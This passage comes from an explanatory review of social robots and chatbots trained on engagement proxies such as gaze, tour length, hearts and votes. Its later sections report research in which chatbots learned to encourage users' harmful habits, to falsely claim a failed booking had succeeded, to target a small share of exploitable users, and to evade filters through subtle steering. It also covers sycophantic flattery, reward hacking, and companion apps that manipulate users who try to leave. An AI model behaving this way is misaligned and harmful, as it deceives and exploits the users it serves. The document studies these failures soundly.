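A designer would have trouble predicting how long a look a particular user prefers. Binetti and colleagues found no link between this preference and any of five personality traits, and no significant difference between men and women. People whose pupils widened faster when they saw the actor preferred longer looks, but the correlation was only 0.18. That accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation, so a robot would learn almost nothing about how long to look by measuring its user's pupils.

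*The Psychologist* criticised the use of recorded clips, since in a real conversation both people adjust their gaze to each other. Binetti and colleagues can point to two experiments from the 1970s with live pairs, which gave 2.95 and 4.66 seconds. *Using dual eye tracking to uncover personal gaze patterns during social interaction* found that people getting acquainted in four-minute conversations looked at each other's faces for about 2.2 seconds at a time, though this may differ from how long they would like to look.

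These figures suggest that behaviour well within the human range can make people uncomfortable. Couples and quarrelling drivers hold each other's gaze for more than five seconds, so a check against the longest human look would pass a robot whose gaze nearly every stranger found too intense. The same is probably true of laughter. A robot that laughed for nine seconds every time would never exceed the actors' maximum, but few people would want to talk to it.

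Some designers already limit how long a robot can look at one person. The gaze software in *Knowing Where to Look* (2022) checks five times a second that the robot has not looked at one user for longer than three to five seconds. By the rough calculation above, five seconds is too long for most people facing a silent stranger, though they may well accept a longer gaze from someone listening to them talk.

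A limit on the length of each look doesn't determine how much of the time the robot should look, and the human figures for this vary widely. In the getting-acquainted conversations, the two people looked at each other's faces about 60 per cent of the time. *A dual mobile eye tracking study on natural eye contact* recorded 14 pairs and found mutual looks 12 per cent of the time. The settings and the definitions of a mutual look differed, so a robot that looks 30 per cent of the time could appear withdrawn or overbearing, depending on which recordings its designer used as reference data.

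### Robots that stare

In *Robotic gaze and human views*, Koller, Weiss and colleagues (2023) varied how much of the time a robot looked away. The robot, a child-sized humanoid called Pepper, asked people about a favourite film and then listened. It turned its head away for 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each ten-second cycle. A human listener looks away about 30 per cent of the time. Koller and colleagues analysed 96 conversations, about 20 for each setting.

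| Robot looked away | Average length of talk (seconds) | Average words spoken | Comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 113 | 180 | 3.70 |
| 30% | 138 | 232 | 3.76 |
| 50% | 168 | 309 | 3.74 |
| 70% | 157 | 272 | 4.04 |
| 90% | 137 | 243 | 3.89 |

People said significantly less to the robot that looked away 10 per cent of the time than to those that looked away 50 or 70 per cent, but comfort ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so the robot that looked away least may have made people somewhat uncomfortable without the questionnaire showing it.

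The people in this experiment also tended to look back at a robot that looked at them. Based on a line fitted to the data, they looked at the robot's face about 69 per cent of the time when it looked away least and 52 per cent when it looked away most. But when the robot stared, people looked back less than the fitted line would predict. Koller and colleagues suggest that these people were avoiding the stare, and conclude that a lot of mutual gaze is not always a sign of comfort.

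Zhang, Beskow and Kjellström (2017), in *Look but Don’t Stare*, had 24 people talk to Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask. The robot looked constantly at half of them, while with the other half it broke eye contact after 1.5 seconds and looked away for 2.5 seconds. When talking about themselves, users rated their nervousness at 4 out of 7 with the staring robot and 2 with the other. Users with the staring robot also took longer to finish a quiz that ended after five correct answers.

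Staring worked badly in both experiments, but two common measures of engagement moved in opposite directions. The table compares Pepper looking away 10 and 70 per cent of the time with Furhat's two behaviours in the quiz. Pepper's gaze shares come from the fitted line.

| | Pepper, talk about a film | Furhat, quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Length with the staring robot | 113 seconds | 203 seconds |
| Length with the other robot | 157 seconds | 121 seconds |
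| Users' gaze at the staring robot | about 69% | 39% |
| Users' gaze at the other robot | about 56% | 60% |

Rewarding either the length of the interaction or users' gaze would have selected the better robot in one experiment and the worse one in the other. Rewarding length would have favoured the staring robot in the quiz, because its users took longer to finish, and rewarding gaze would have favoured it in the film conversation.

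The difference in quiz times is large, but staring may not be its only cause. Furhat's other behaviour responded to where the user was looking, so users may have liked its responsiveness as well as the breaks in eye contact. The nervousness result was only just statistically significant, and nervousness was one of many questionnaire items that Zhang and colleagues compared.

Other robots can get users to look at them more without improving how users rate them. In *The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors*, about 180 people had a simulated health care conversation with a small humanoid robot. They looked at it 79 per cent of the time if it leaned forward and 69 per cent if it did not, but rated its empathy and attentiveness about the same either way. An agent rewarded for gaze, as iMime was, would learn to lean forward.

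The agent might also fail to learn how staring affects people. In Koller and colleagues' experiment, people's glances did not coincide with the robot's individual head turns, so the robot's effect on them appeared only over the whole conversation. An agent that looks 2.5 seconds ahead, like the laughing robot, could hardly have learned that its own gaze had made a conversation shorter.

### Whether people want human timing

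Conversations with Pepper were longest when the robot looked away 50 or 70 per cent of the time, though neither differed significantly from the human-like 30 per cent. This does not suggest that people want a machine to behave exactly like a person. Koller and colleagues conclude that designers can depart from human timing when they have a technical reason to, such as when a robot with a camera in its head needs to look at something else.

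Their design allows another explanation. Each cycle lasted ten seconds, so a robot that looked away for less of the time also looked at the user for longer at a stretch. When it looked away for 30 per cent of the time, as humans do, a single look could last seven seconds, about twice the length that Binetti and colleagues' visitors preferred. At 70 per cent, a look could last no more than three seconds. People may therefore have talked for longer to the robots that looked away more because each look was closer to a human length. Matching the human share of time spent looking away had pushed the length of a look out of the human range, and a check on the share alone would have missed this.

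People's comfort also depends on how a robot moves. In a pilot, Zhang and colleagues had Furhat turn its whole head away after two seconds of eye contact, and people disliked the fast mechanical movement. The final version moved only its projected eyes. The timing of a human glance may be wrong for a robot that has to turn its whole head, even if it suits one that can move just its eyes.

Human timing has more support for a listener's nods and murmurs. In *Backchannels*, people watched a real speaker next to an animated listener and rated how human-like the listener's responses were. Responses scored higher when they came at the same moments as the original listener's than when they came at random, and ratings fell when there were too few or too many per minute. But the raters were bystanders, so the experiment does not show what the speaker would have preferred. There is also no single human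 rate to copy, since *Backchannel behavior is idiosyncratic* (2024) found that some listeners respond much more actively than others to the same speaker.

People also behave differently towards robots, which makes it harder to use human conversations as training data. *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people look at a robot for longer than at a person in the same task. In *Emotionally Specific Backchanneling in Social Human-Robot Interaction and Human-Human Interaction*, Shahverdi, Rousso and colleagues had 28 people listen to a happy story and a sad one, told either by a Furhat robot or by a young woman. Listeners gave the robot an average of 11.9 emotional backchannels, such as a smile or a sad "oh", and the woman 5.0, although the researchers had expected the woman to receive more.

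A pace score would therefore have rated the robot as the more engaging storyteller. Perhaps it was, but listeners may also exaggerate their reactions to a machine to make sure it notices, or because it is new to them. The only human storyteller read from a tablet, so a better performer might have narrowed the gap. Shahverdi and colleagues conclude that robots should learn at least partly from conversations between people and robots.

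### Robots that learned from engagement

In the tests described so far, designers fixed the robots' behaviour in advance. Three other projects each trained a machine on a measure of engagement and then tested it with people, and all three report that it worked.

In *Training socially engaging robots*, the follow-up to the laughter studies, the agent learned to nod and smile instead of laugh, again by offline reinforcement learning with engagement as the reward. In *Backchannel Generation with Batch RL*, Hussain, Erzin and colleagues (2020) made a demonstration video by replacing one of the actors in an old recording with an animated Furhat, which the other actor could not react to. For the live test, people played a story-shaping game with an expressive robot head. According to Shahverdi and colleagues, the players clearly preferred the learned nods and smiles to ones produced by fixed rules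 or at random.

The robot's designers also calculated how engaged the players were, using the same kinds of connection event that the reward for pace was based on. High values are therefore evidence that the learned policy can earn its reward from live people, not only in estimates made from recordings. They are not independent evidence that the players enjoyed the game. The players' own opinions are a better guide to that, and these were also favourable, so the proxy and the real aim seem to have improved together in this case.

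This result doesn't show that people would have accepted the laughing robot, because a laugh that lasts too long stops the conversation. A nod is silent, so the speaker can carry on, and a smile that lasts too long is only odd.

In the second project, *Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022), a guide robot called Lindsey kept learning from visitors while it worked in a museum in Lincoln. About once a second, a network used the robot's camera to score the visitors' engagement from 0 to 1. After each action, the robot received a reward based on whether the average score had been low, medium or high.

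The robot Lindsey had 11 actions, such as going to a particular exhibit, describing it, adding more detail or ending the tour. Rules limited which actions could come next, so it could not describe an exhibit before reaching it or take people to the same one twice. Within those rules, it chose the order of the exhibits and when to add detail. The learning method gave a bonus to actions Lindsey had rarely tried, to encourage exploration.

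Before this period, Lindsey had given thousands of tours in a fixed order, and the learning method started from records of those tours. In an early analysis, visitors completed only about 18 per cent of the fixed tours. During eight weeks of learning, the average number of stops rose by 22.8 per cent and the rate of completed tours by over 30 per cent. Del Duchetto and Hanheide then switched back to the fixed tours for two weeks, and both figures fell to about their old levels. This makes it much less likely that the gains came from visitors becoming more patient after lockdown.

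The learned behaviour was also sensible. As a human guide might, Lindsey gave extra detail mostly at the start of a tour, and later only if the visitors still seemed at least moderately engaged.

However, the camera-based engagement score, which the robot was meant to maximise, fell during the learning period. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made engagement harder to detect. But the score was higher again in the two weeks of fixed tours that followed, so masks can explain the drop only if fewer visitors wore them by then.

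Another explanation is that every action earned a reward above zero, so a longer tour could earn more in total even if visitors were less engaged at each moment. Ten actions with an average reward of 0.5 earn 5.0, while thirteen with an average of 0.4 earn 5.2. If so, Lindsey learned to keep people on the tour more than to interest them. Still, visitors could leave whenever they liked, so their staying is better evidence that they wanted to stay than it would be for paid volunteers in a laboratory.

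The third project trained a machine with no human counterpart, a room-sized interactive sculpture at the Royal Ontario Museum (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to Engage with Interactive Systems*). Sculptures of this kind can have dozens of sensors and hundreds of moving or lit parts. The learning agent adjusted the settings of behaviours the designers had already written, and its reward combined how many people were present with how actively they interacted.

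Over three weeks, Meng and colleagues compared the learning agent with the fixed behaviours. The learned behaviour produced higher engagement, and visitors who filled in a survey also liked it better. The survey is stronger evidence, because a crowded afternoon could raise the engagement score whatever the sculpture did.

People have no behaviour equivalent to this sculpture's, so nobody could have compared it with recordings of them. The designers' choices kept it within reasonable limits, and a mistaken reward can do little damage when every available action is tolerable. Lindsey's designers limited it too, so at worst it could present exhibits in a dull order or give an unwanted description.

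Lindsey could also correct its value estimates from visitors' live reactions. The laughing robot had neither protection. Although it had only two actions, compared with Lindsey's eleven, it chose between them 40 times a second and could string them together into a laugh of any length.

### When engagement competes with the task

A robot that people enjoy can still distract them from their task. In *Exploring task and social engagement in companion social robots* (Ravandi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), 58 engineering students played a memory game with a Furhat robot beside the screen. They memorised the positions of white squares on a grid, in three blocks of eight trials. After each block, the robot either told them how well they had done, made a friendly remark and asked how they felt, or mixed the two kinds of feedback. The robot's lines were scripted, so it was not an agent trained on engagement.

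The first block served as a baseline, because the students had not yet heard this feedback.

| Feedback | Accuracy in first block | Accuracy in later blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 67.7% | 77.2% |
| Emotional | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Mixed | 71.0% | 73.9% |

In the later blocks, students given emotional feedback looked at the robot in roughly 1.8 of every 8 trials, compared with 0.7 for those given performance feedback. Ravandi and colleagues count eye contact as a sign of social engagement. A tutoring robot rewarded for eye contact would therefore learn to ask students how they felt, and its students would score almost 15 percentage points lower than students given performance feedback.

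Wrong answers might have caused some of the looks at the robot, but too few to explain the difference. Students looked at the robot in 26 per cent of trials after a wrong answer and 16 per cent after a right one. At those rates, an extra 15 wrong answers in every 100 would add only about 0.12 looks per eight trials, a tenth of the difference.

It is harder to tell whether the friendly remarks hurt performance or the information about scores helped it. The fall from 68.4 to 62.5 per cent suggests some harm. Still, friendly remarks and information about scores seem to be compatible, since students who received both did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, and they found the robot more user-friendly than students who received only emotional feedback did. A designer who cares about learning could therefore keep the friendliness, but would need to include the students' results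 in the reward.

Users can pay more attention to a robot without doing worse at the task. In Zhang and colleagues' quiz, users looked more at the robot that broke eye contact and also finished sooner. But they were answering the robot's questions, whereas Ravandi and colleagues' students had to look away from their game to see the robot. *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021) tracked people's gaze while they played a game with a robot and while they chatted with it. According to Koller and colleagues' summary, people who looked at the robot more during the game did worse at it, while those who looked away during the chat tended to find the robot uncanny. Since looking at the robot can be a distraction during a game but a sign of ease during a chat, a reward for gaze would need to depend on what the user is doing.

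### Novelty, volunteers and short meetings

Of the 96 people who talked to Pepper, 61 had never interacted with a robot before and none did so regularly. They may have tolerated its stare because they were curious, or disliked it because they were already nervous.

Evidence is mixed on how people respond to a robot as the novelty fades. In *I Can See it in Your Eyes*, people found the robot less uncanny over repeated meetings and looked at it more. Koller and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people looked at a robot's head less as the interaction went on, and another in which those who spent more time with a robot had less favourable attitudes towards it. A short test could therefore make a robot seem either better or worse than it would after a month.

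The volunteers were also a narrow group. Koller and colleagues recruited mostly students at a technical university, with an average age of 24, and Ravandi and colleagues recruited students aged 18 to 24. Binetti and colleagues tested a much wider range of people, but only on video. None of these groups can represent the people with dementia for whom iMime was designed, who may find a staring machine more frightening and be less able to walk away from it.

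The museum projects lasted for weeks, but an ordinary visitor meets a museum robot once. Lindsey learned what keeps a stranger on a tour. A companion robot that learned the same way would adjust to one person day after day, and an irritation too slight to end a single conversation could build up over months.

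## Chatbots trained on user feedback: simulated users and deployed products

Many people use the same chatbot every day, and its developer can train it on millions of users' reactions. Testing on real people how badly this training can go wrong would be expensive and often unethical, so the most controlled evidence comes from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users played by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of the study's conversations.

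Training ran in rounds. In each round, the model answered a large set of opening messages and the simulated users rated the conversations. The training method then made replies like the upvoted ones more likely and replies like the downvoted ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model. Williams and colleagues continued until the ratings stopped rising. They tried four settings:

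| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Supporting a habit the user wants to indulge, such as drug use | To encourage the habit, even with practical advice |
| Help with a booking | Hiding the fact that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying the action, such as smoking, and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
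| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the method finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and safety training had made harmful replies rare. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave harmfully.

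The simulated users are the weak point of these experiments. In the setting with risky actions, users who went ahead always had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The booking setting is more convincing because real users, like the simulated ones, can't see that the booking tool has failed. The experiments show that a chatbot trained on user votes can learn to exploit a weakness in how users vote, but they don't show how common such weaknesses are among real users.

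The booking setting also shows how a comparison with human recordings could fail. Travel agents often say "your flight is booked", so a chatbot that says it falsely would closely match their wording. To catch this, the designer would have to compare the chatbot with human agents only in conversations where the booking failed.

### Two users in a hundred

Few real users would upvote a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of simulated user. Exploitable users, described in the model's background information as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, upvoted encouragement of a harmful habit. The other users, described as independent, upvoted sound advice.

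Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else normal advice. It could tell these users apart by other differences in their background information, even when nobody was explicitly described as gullible. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) had argued on theoretical grounds that an algorithm choosing posts for a social network could learn to manipulate people without its operator intending it, because it has detailed data about them and receives their response to each attempt. The therapy experiment produced this kind of targeting with simulated users.

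An example with invented numbers shows how a comparison with people could miss it. Suppose human counsellors encourage a harmful habit in 1 per cent of conversations, whoever the client is. A chatbot does the same with 98 per cent of its users, but encourages the other 2 per cent in nine conversations out of ten. Its overall rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90% = 2.8%

| Users compared | Counsellors | Chatbot | KL(agent, people) |
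|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1% | 2.8% | 0.011 |
| Exploitable users only | 1% | 90% | 3.8 |
| Other users only | 1% | 1% | 0 |

In 100 randomly chosen conversations, the designer would expect about three encouraging replies from the chatbot and one from the counsellors, a difference that could easily be chance. In 100 conversations with exploitable users, the chatbot would give about 90 encouraging replies. A chatbot that encouraged exploitable users half the time and never encouraged anyone else would pass the pooled check perfectly, because its overall rate would be exactly 1 per cent.

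Comparing groups of users works only if the designer divides them in the right way. If exploitable users were spread evenly across ages, a comparison by age would show the same 2.8 per cent in every group. The designer can avoid having to guess the right groups by scoring each user separately. Suppose 10,000 users each have two conversations about a harmful habit, and the designer lists everyone whom the chatbot encouraged both times. The list would include about 162 of the 200 exploitable users and only one of the other 9,800. This works well because the chatbot treats the two kinds of user very differently in this example. Detecting a smaller difference would take more conversations per user than most users provide.

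Williams and colleagues also gave their trained models two public tests for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery, and one for toxic language. Training often made no difference to the scores, even when every simulated user was exploitable. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent exploitable users scored the same as before training. This makes sense, because general tests are unlikely to contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

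The researchers' attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes made it harder to detect. When they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, the therapy model still encouraged harmful habits, but its scores on the public tests improved. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filtering model often missed such subtle steering, though it was good at detecting the open encouragement of harmful habits in the therapy setting.

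Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let the therapy model reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Training on real users' reactions

Two companies have described what happened when they trained chatbots on real users' reactions, and Meta's account is the clearer one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Love Reactions, the hearts that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They chose hearts over thumbs-up votes partly because hearts better predicted retention, although only about one message in 1,000 received one. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared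 with 5 per cent for thumbs-up votes.

Meta therefore used hearts as a proxy for satisfaction, and chose them partly because they correlated with retention. But people who enjoy chatting to a machine may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case training a chatbot to earn hearts would not necessarily increase retention.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They compared the versions in an A/B test, which assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million messages.

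The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the one with a weight of zero, and the one with 0.3 received 28 per cent more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Han and colleagues consider 0.1 a healthy balance.

They also found that too much weight on hearts led to reward hacking. The chatbot began to add repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot had probably learned to say goodbye itself. A comparison with human conversations would easily catch this, because people rarely say goodbye over and over. A reward for longer conversations would encourage the opposite behaviour.

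The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so this is direct evidence that training on real users' reactions changed how a chatbot behaved. The other company's account is less conclusive but concerns a much more serious failure.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and a day later it began restoring the earlier version.

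The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a further reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that votes can favour agreeable replies. It also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

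OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before the release:

- Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mostly with its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.
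- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things. If the new reward had taught the model to win votes by flattering people, the model would probably do well on that measure, so the test could hardly reveal the problem. The testers' impressions were the only evidence against releasing the update.

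OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so the role of the votes is likely but unproven. Meta's comparison makes that role more plausible, since training on a similar signal made its chatbot gushing too.

In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let some users try updates early, and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The last promise matters most because it lets testers' unease outweigh good test results. Long-term satisfaction is a better aim than votes, but OpenAI would still have to measure it through a proxy, and the most convenient one is whether people come back.

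### When the user says goodbye

A company that wants people to keep talking has the most to gain when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends, partners or fictional characters, respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran 200 of these conversations on each app and judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

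| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the five apps other than Flourish was 37.4 per cent. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

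De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or go on talking for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
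| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.93 |

In a statistical analysis of people's reported feelings, curiosity helped explain why hinting at one more thing kept them chatting, and anger helped explain the extra messages they sent after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

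This is a clear case of a proxy reward rising for the wrong reason. Under the simplest scheme that Irvine and colleagues used at Chai, an irritated "I said I'm leaving" would have counted in favour of the reply that provoked it. The extra minutes may not help the company either, because in a further experiment manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the farewells were needy or coercive.

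However, the audit doesn't show that training on engagement produced these replies. De Freitas and colleagues tested finished apps from the outside, and a chatbot could plead for other reasons. The company may have told it to, the person who created the character may have wanted a clingy one, or a model trained on fiction may be imitating lovers who beg each other to stay.

Chai's result is a reason for caution about linking manipulative farewells to engagement training. Its engagement training is the best documented of the audited apps, yet of the five apps that used manipulative farewells, it used them least. Irvine and colleagues had Chai's chatbot generate several candidate replies and send the one that a reward model rated most engaging. This increased the average length of conversations by up to 70 per cent and retention by more than 30 per cent. However, the audit took place about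 two years after their paper, so the app may have changed, and the other companies may train for engagement just as hard without publishing it.

Unlike the others, Flourish is a well-being app, and it is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social aim. Its score of zero shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without trying to keep them talking, but we can't tell from one app whether its purpose, training or instructions explain this.

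De Freitas and colleagues did not measure how often people respond to a goodbye in these ways. The most common tactic in the audit was a remark like "You're leaving already?", which is also an ordinary thing for a host to say. A human baseline would help to separate politeness from pressure. It would have to come from replies to goodbyes alone, because these are a tiny part of all conversation. In records from three chatbots, including Flourish, only 12 to 23 per cent of conversations contained a goodbye. If 37 per cent of those drew a manipulative reply, 4 to 9 per cent of all conversations would contain one. With 20 chatbot replies per conversation, that would be less than half a per cent of replies, which a comparison across all replies could easily miss.

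### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with people on how often they approve of what a user has done. One of their data sets contains 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a person. They had GPT-4o label each human and machine answer by whether it explicitly affirmed the user's actions. This is a distribution-matching check with two bins, affirming and not affirming.

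Among answers that took a clear position, people affirmed the user 39 per cent of the time, while the models did so 77 to 94 per cent of the time, averaging 87 per cent. The models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often as people did on these requests, a gap of 48 percentage points, although the paper's summary gives the overall difference as "49% more often". For GPT-4o, at 91 per cent, KL(agent, people) is 0.60. At that rate, someone who knew both percentages would need about eight clear verdicts to reach odds of 100 to 1 that they came from GPT-4o and not from people.

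Only a minority of answers "took a clear position". The rest affirmed the user only implicitly or were neutral, and Cheng and colleagues left them out because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit affirmation from neutrality. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts needed to calculate shares of all answers.

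| | Clearly affirmed | Clearly did not affirm | Implicit or neutral | Affirmed, as a share of clear positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 5% | 77% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

Mistral-7B openly affirmed users slightly less often than people did. Its KL divergence from people would be about 0.001 if the check used the share of all answers that clearly affirm the user, but 0.30 if it counted only answers that take a clear position. Whether this model looks human therefore depends on which statistic the check uses.

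The difference that holds for all 11 models is that they disagreed less often than people did. People openly withheld approval in 19 per cent of their answers, and the models did so in 2 to 7 per cent. "Chatbots rarely tell users they are wrong" is therefore a safer summary of these data than "chatbots constantly praise users", although GPT-5 did both.

None of this shows how the models came to behave this way. Cheng and colleagues write that training for immediate satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. That is a reasonable inference, supported by the accounts from Meta and OpenAI, but Cheng and colleagues did not compare any model before and after training on feedback. Williams and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text that models first learn from.

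### Whether to match people

Nearly 99 per cent of the human answers came from Reddit, mostly the comment with the most votes under each post. Professional advice columnists wrote the other 39 answers. A popular comment from a stranger may well be blunter than advice from a friend or counsellor, so the 39 per cent approval rate describes one kind of adviser. Cheng and colleagues say they do not mean it as a target for models.

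Their second data set has a more serious problem of this kind. It contains 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose top comment said the writer was in the wrong, so the human approval rate is zero by construction. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. But individual people would sometimes disagree with the top comment too, so comparing people with people would also show a gap. Cheng and colleagues report that their finding holds with other baselines, including the judgements of paid online workers, so the choice of comments probably does not explain the whole difference.

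The main weakness of a pooled approval rate is that it doesn't measure whether a chatbot approves of the particular users who deserve it, which good advice depends on. Even a perfect human baseline would not fix this. A chatbot could match the human rate exactly by approving of a random 39 per cent of users, while reassuring bullies and scolding their victims.

One test for favouritism towards the user needs no human approval rate. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave a chatbot the same dispute twice, once from each side. The Reddit community had judged the original writer not to be at fault, so a chatbot that also clears the other party is probably agreeing with whoever is speaking. With ordinary instructions, the chatbot cleared both parties in 25 per cent of nearly 1,600 disputes. Instructions to be objective reduced the figure to 19 per cent, and instructions to be mildly sycophantic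 raised it to 41 per cent. A developer can run the test without collecting new human data, but it can't detect a chatbot that is wrong in a consistent way, such as one that always blames the younger person.

People also don't dislike everything that counts as sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, measures several aspects of it separately. Raters associated excitement, but not obsequiousness, with a good impression of the chatbot, and sycophancy overlapped with empathy. A developer who only lowered the approval rate to the human level might therefore remove warmth that users value and leave the obsequiousness.

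Approval's effect on users is a stronger reason to worry about it. Cheng and colleagues tested this effect in experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unacceptable. People who talked to the approving version felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher for quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

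If people do return more often to a chatbot that approves of them, training on return visits instead of votes would still reward flattery. However, the experiment had no neutral version, so people may have been avoiding the chatbot that condemned them, and might have liked a neutral one just as much as the flattering one.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a limit to how much flattery people want from a chatbot. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The standard chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less keen to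 use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker.

The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly sycophantic chatbot with a very sycophantic one. Users may want moderate agreement and dislike both extremes. A chatbot trained on their reactions would then learn to agree a moderate amount, which could still be well above what is good for them.

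Conlon and Schwardmann's results on harm are also more reassuring. The standard chatbot favoured each person's leaning, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together than those who decided without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent had expected the opposite. The chatbot apparently gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users have learned to discount the flattery. However, the decisions in the study were mostly about money and policy, where facts and calculations help. Information may be less useful to someone who wants to hear that a quarrel was the other person's fault.

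They also sent standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic. This counts against the prediction that competition for users must make chatbots steadily more flattering. But they measured only first replies to people facing a decision, so they could have missed a chatbot that became more flattering over weeks of conversation, or only with certain users.
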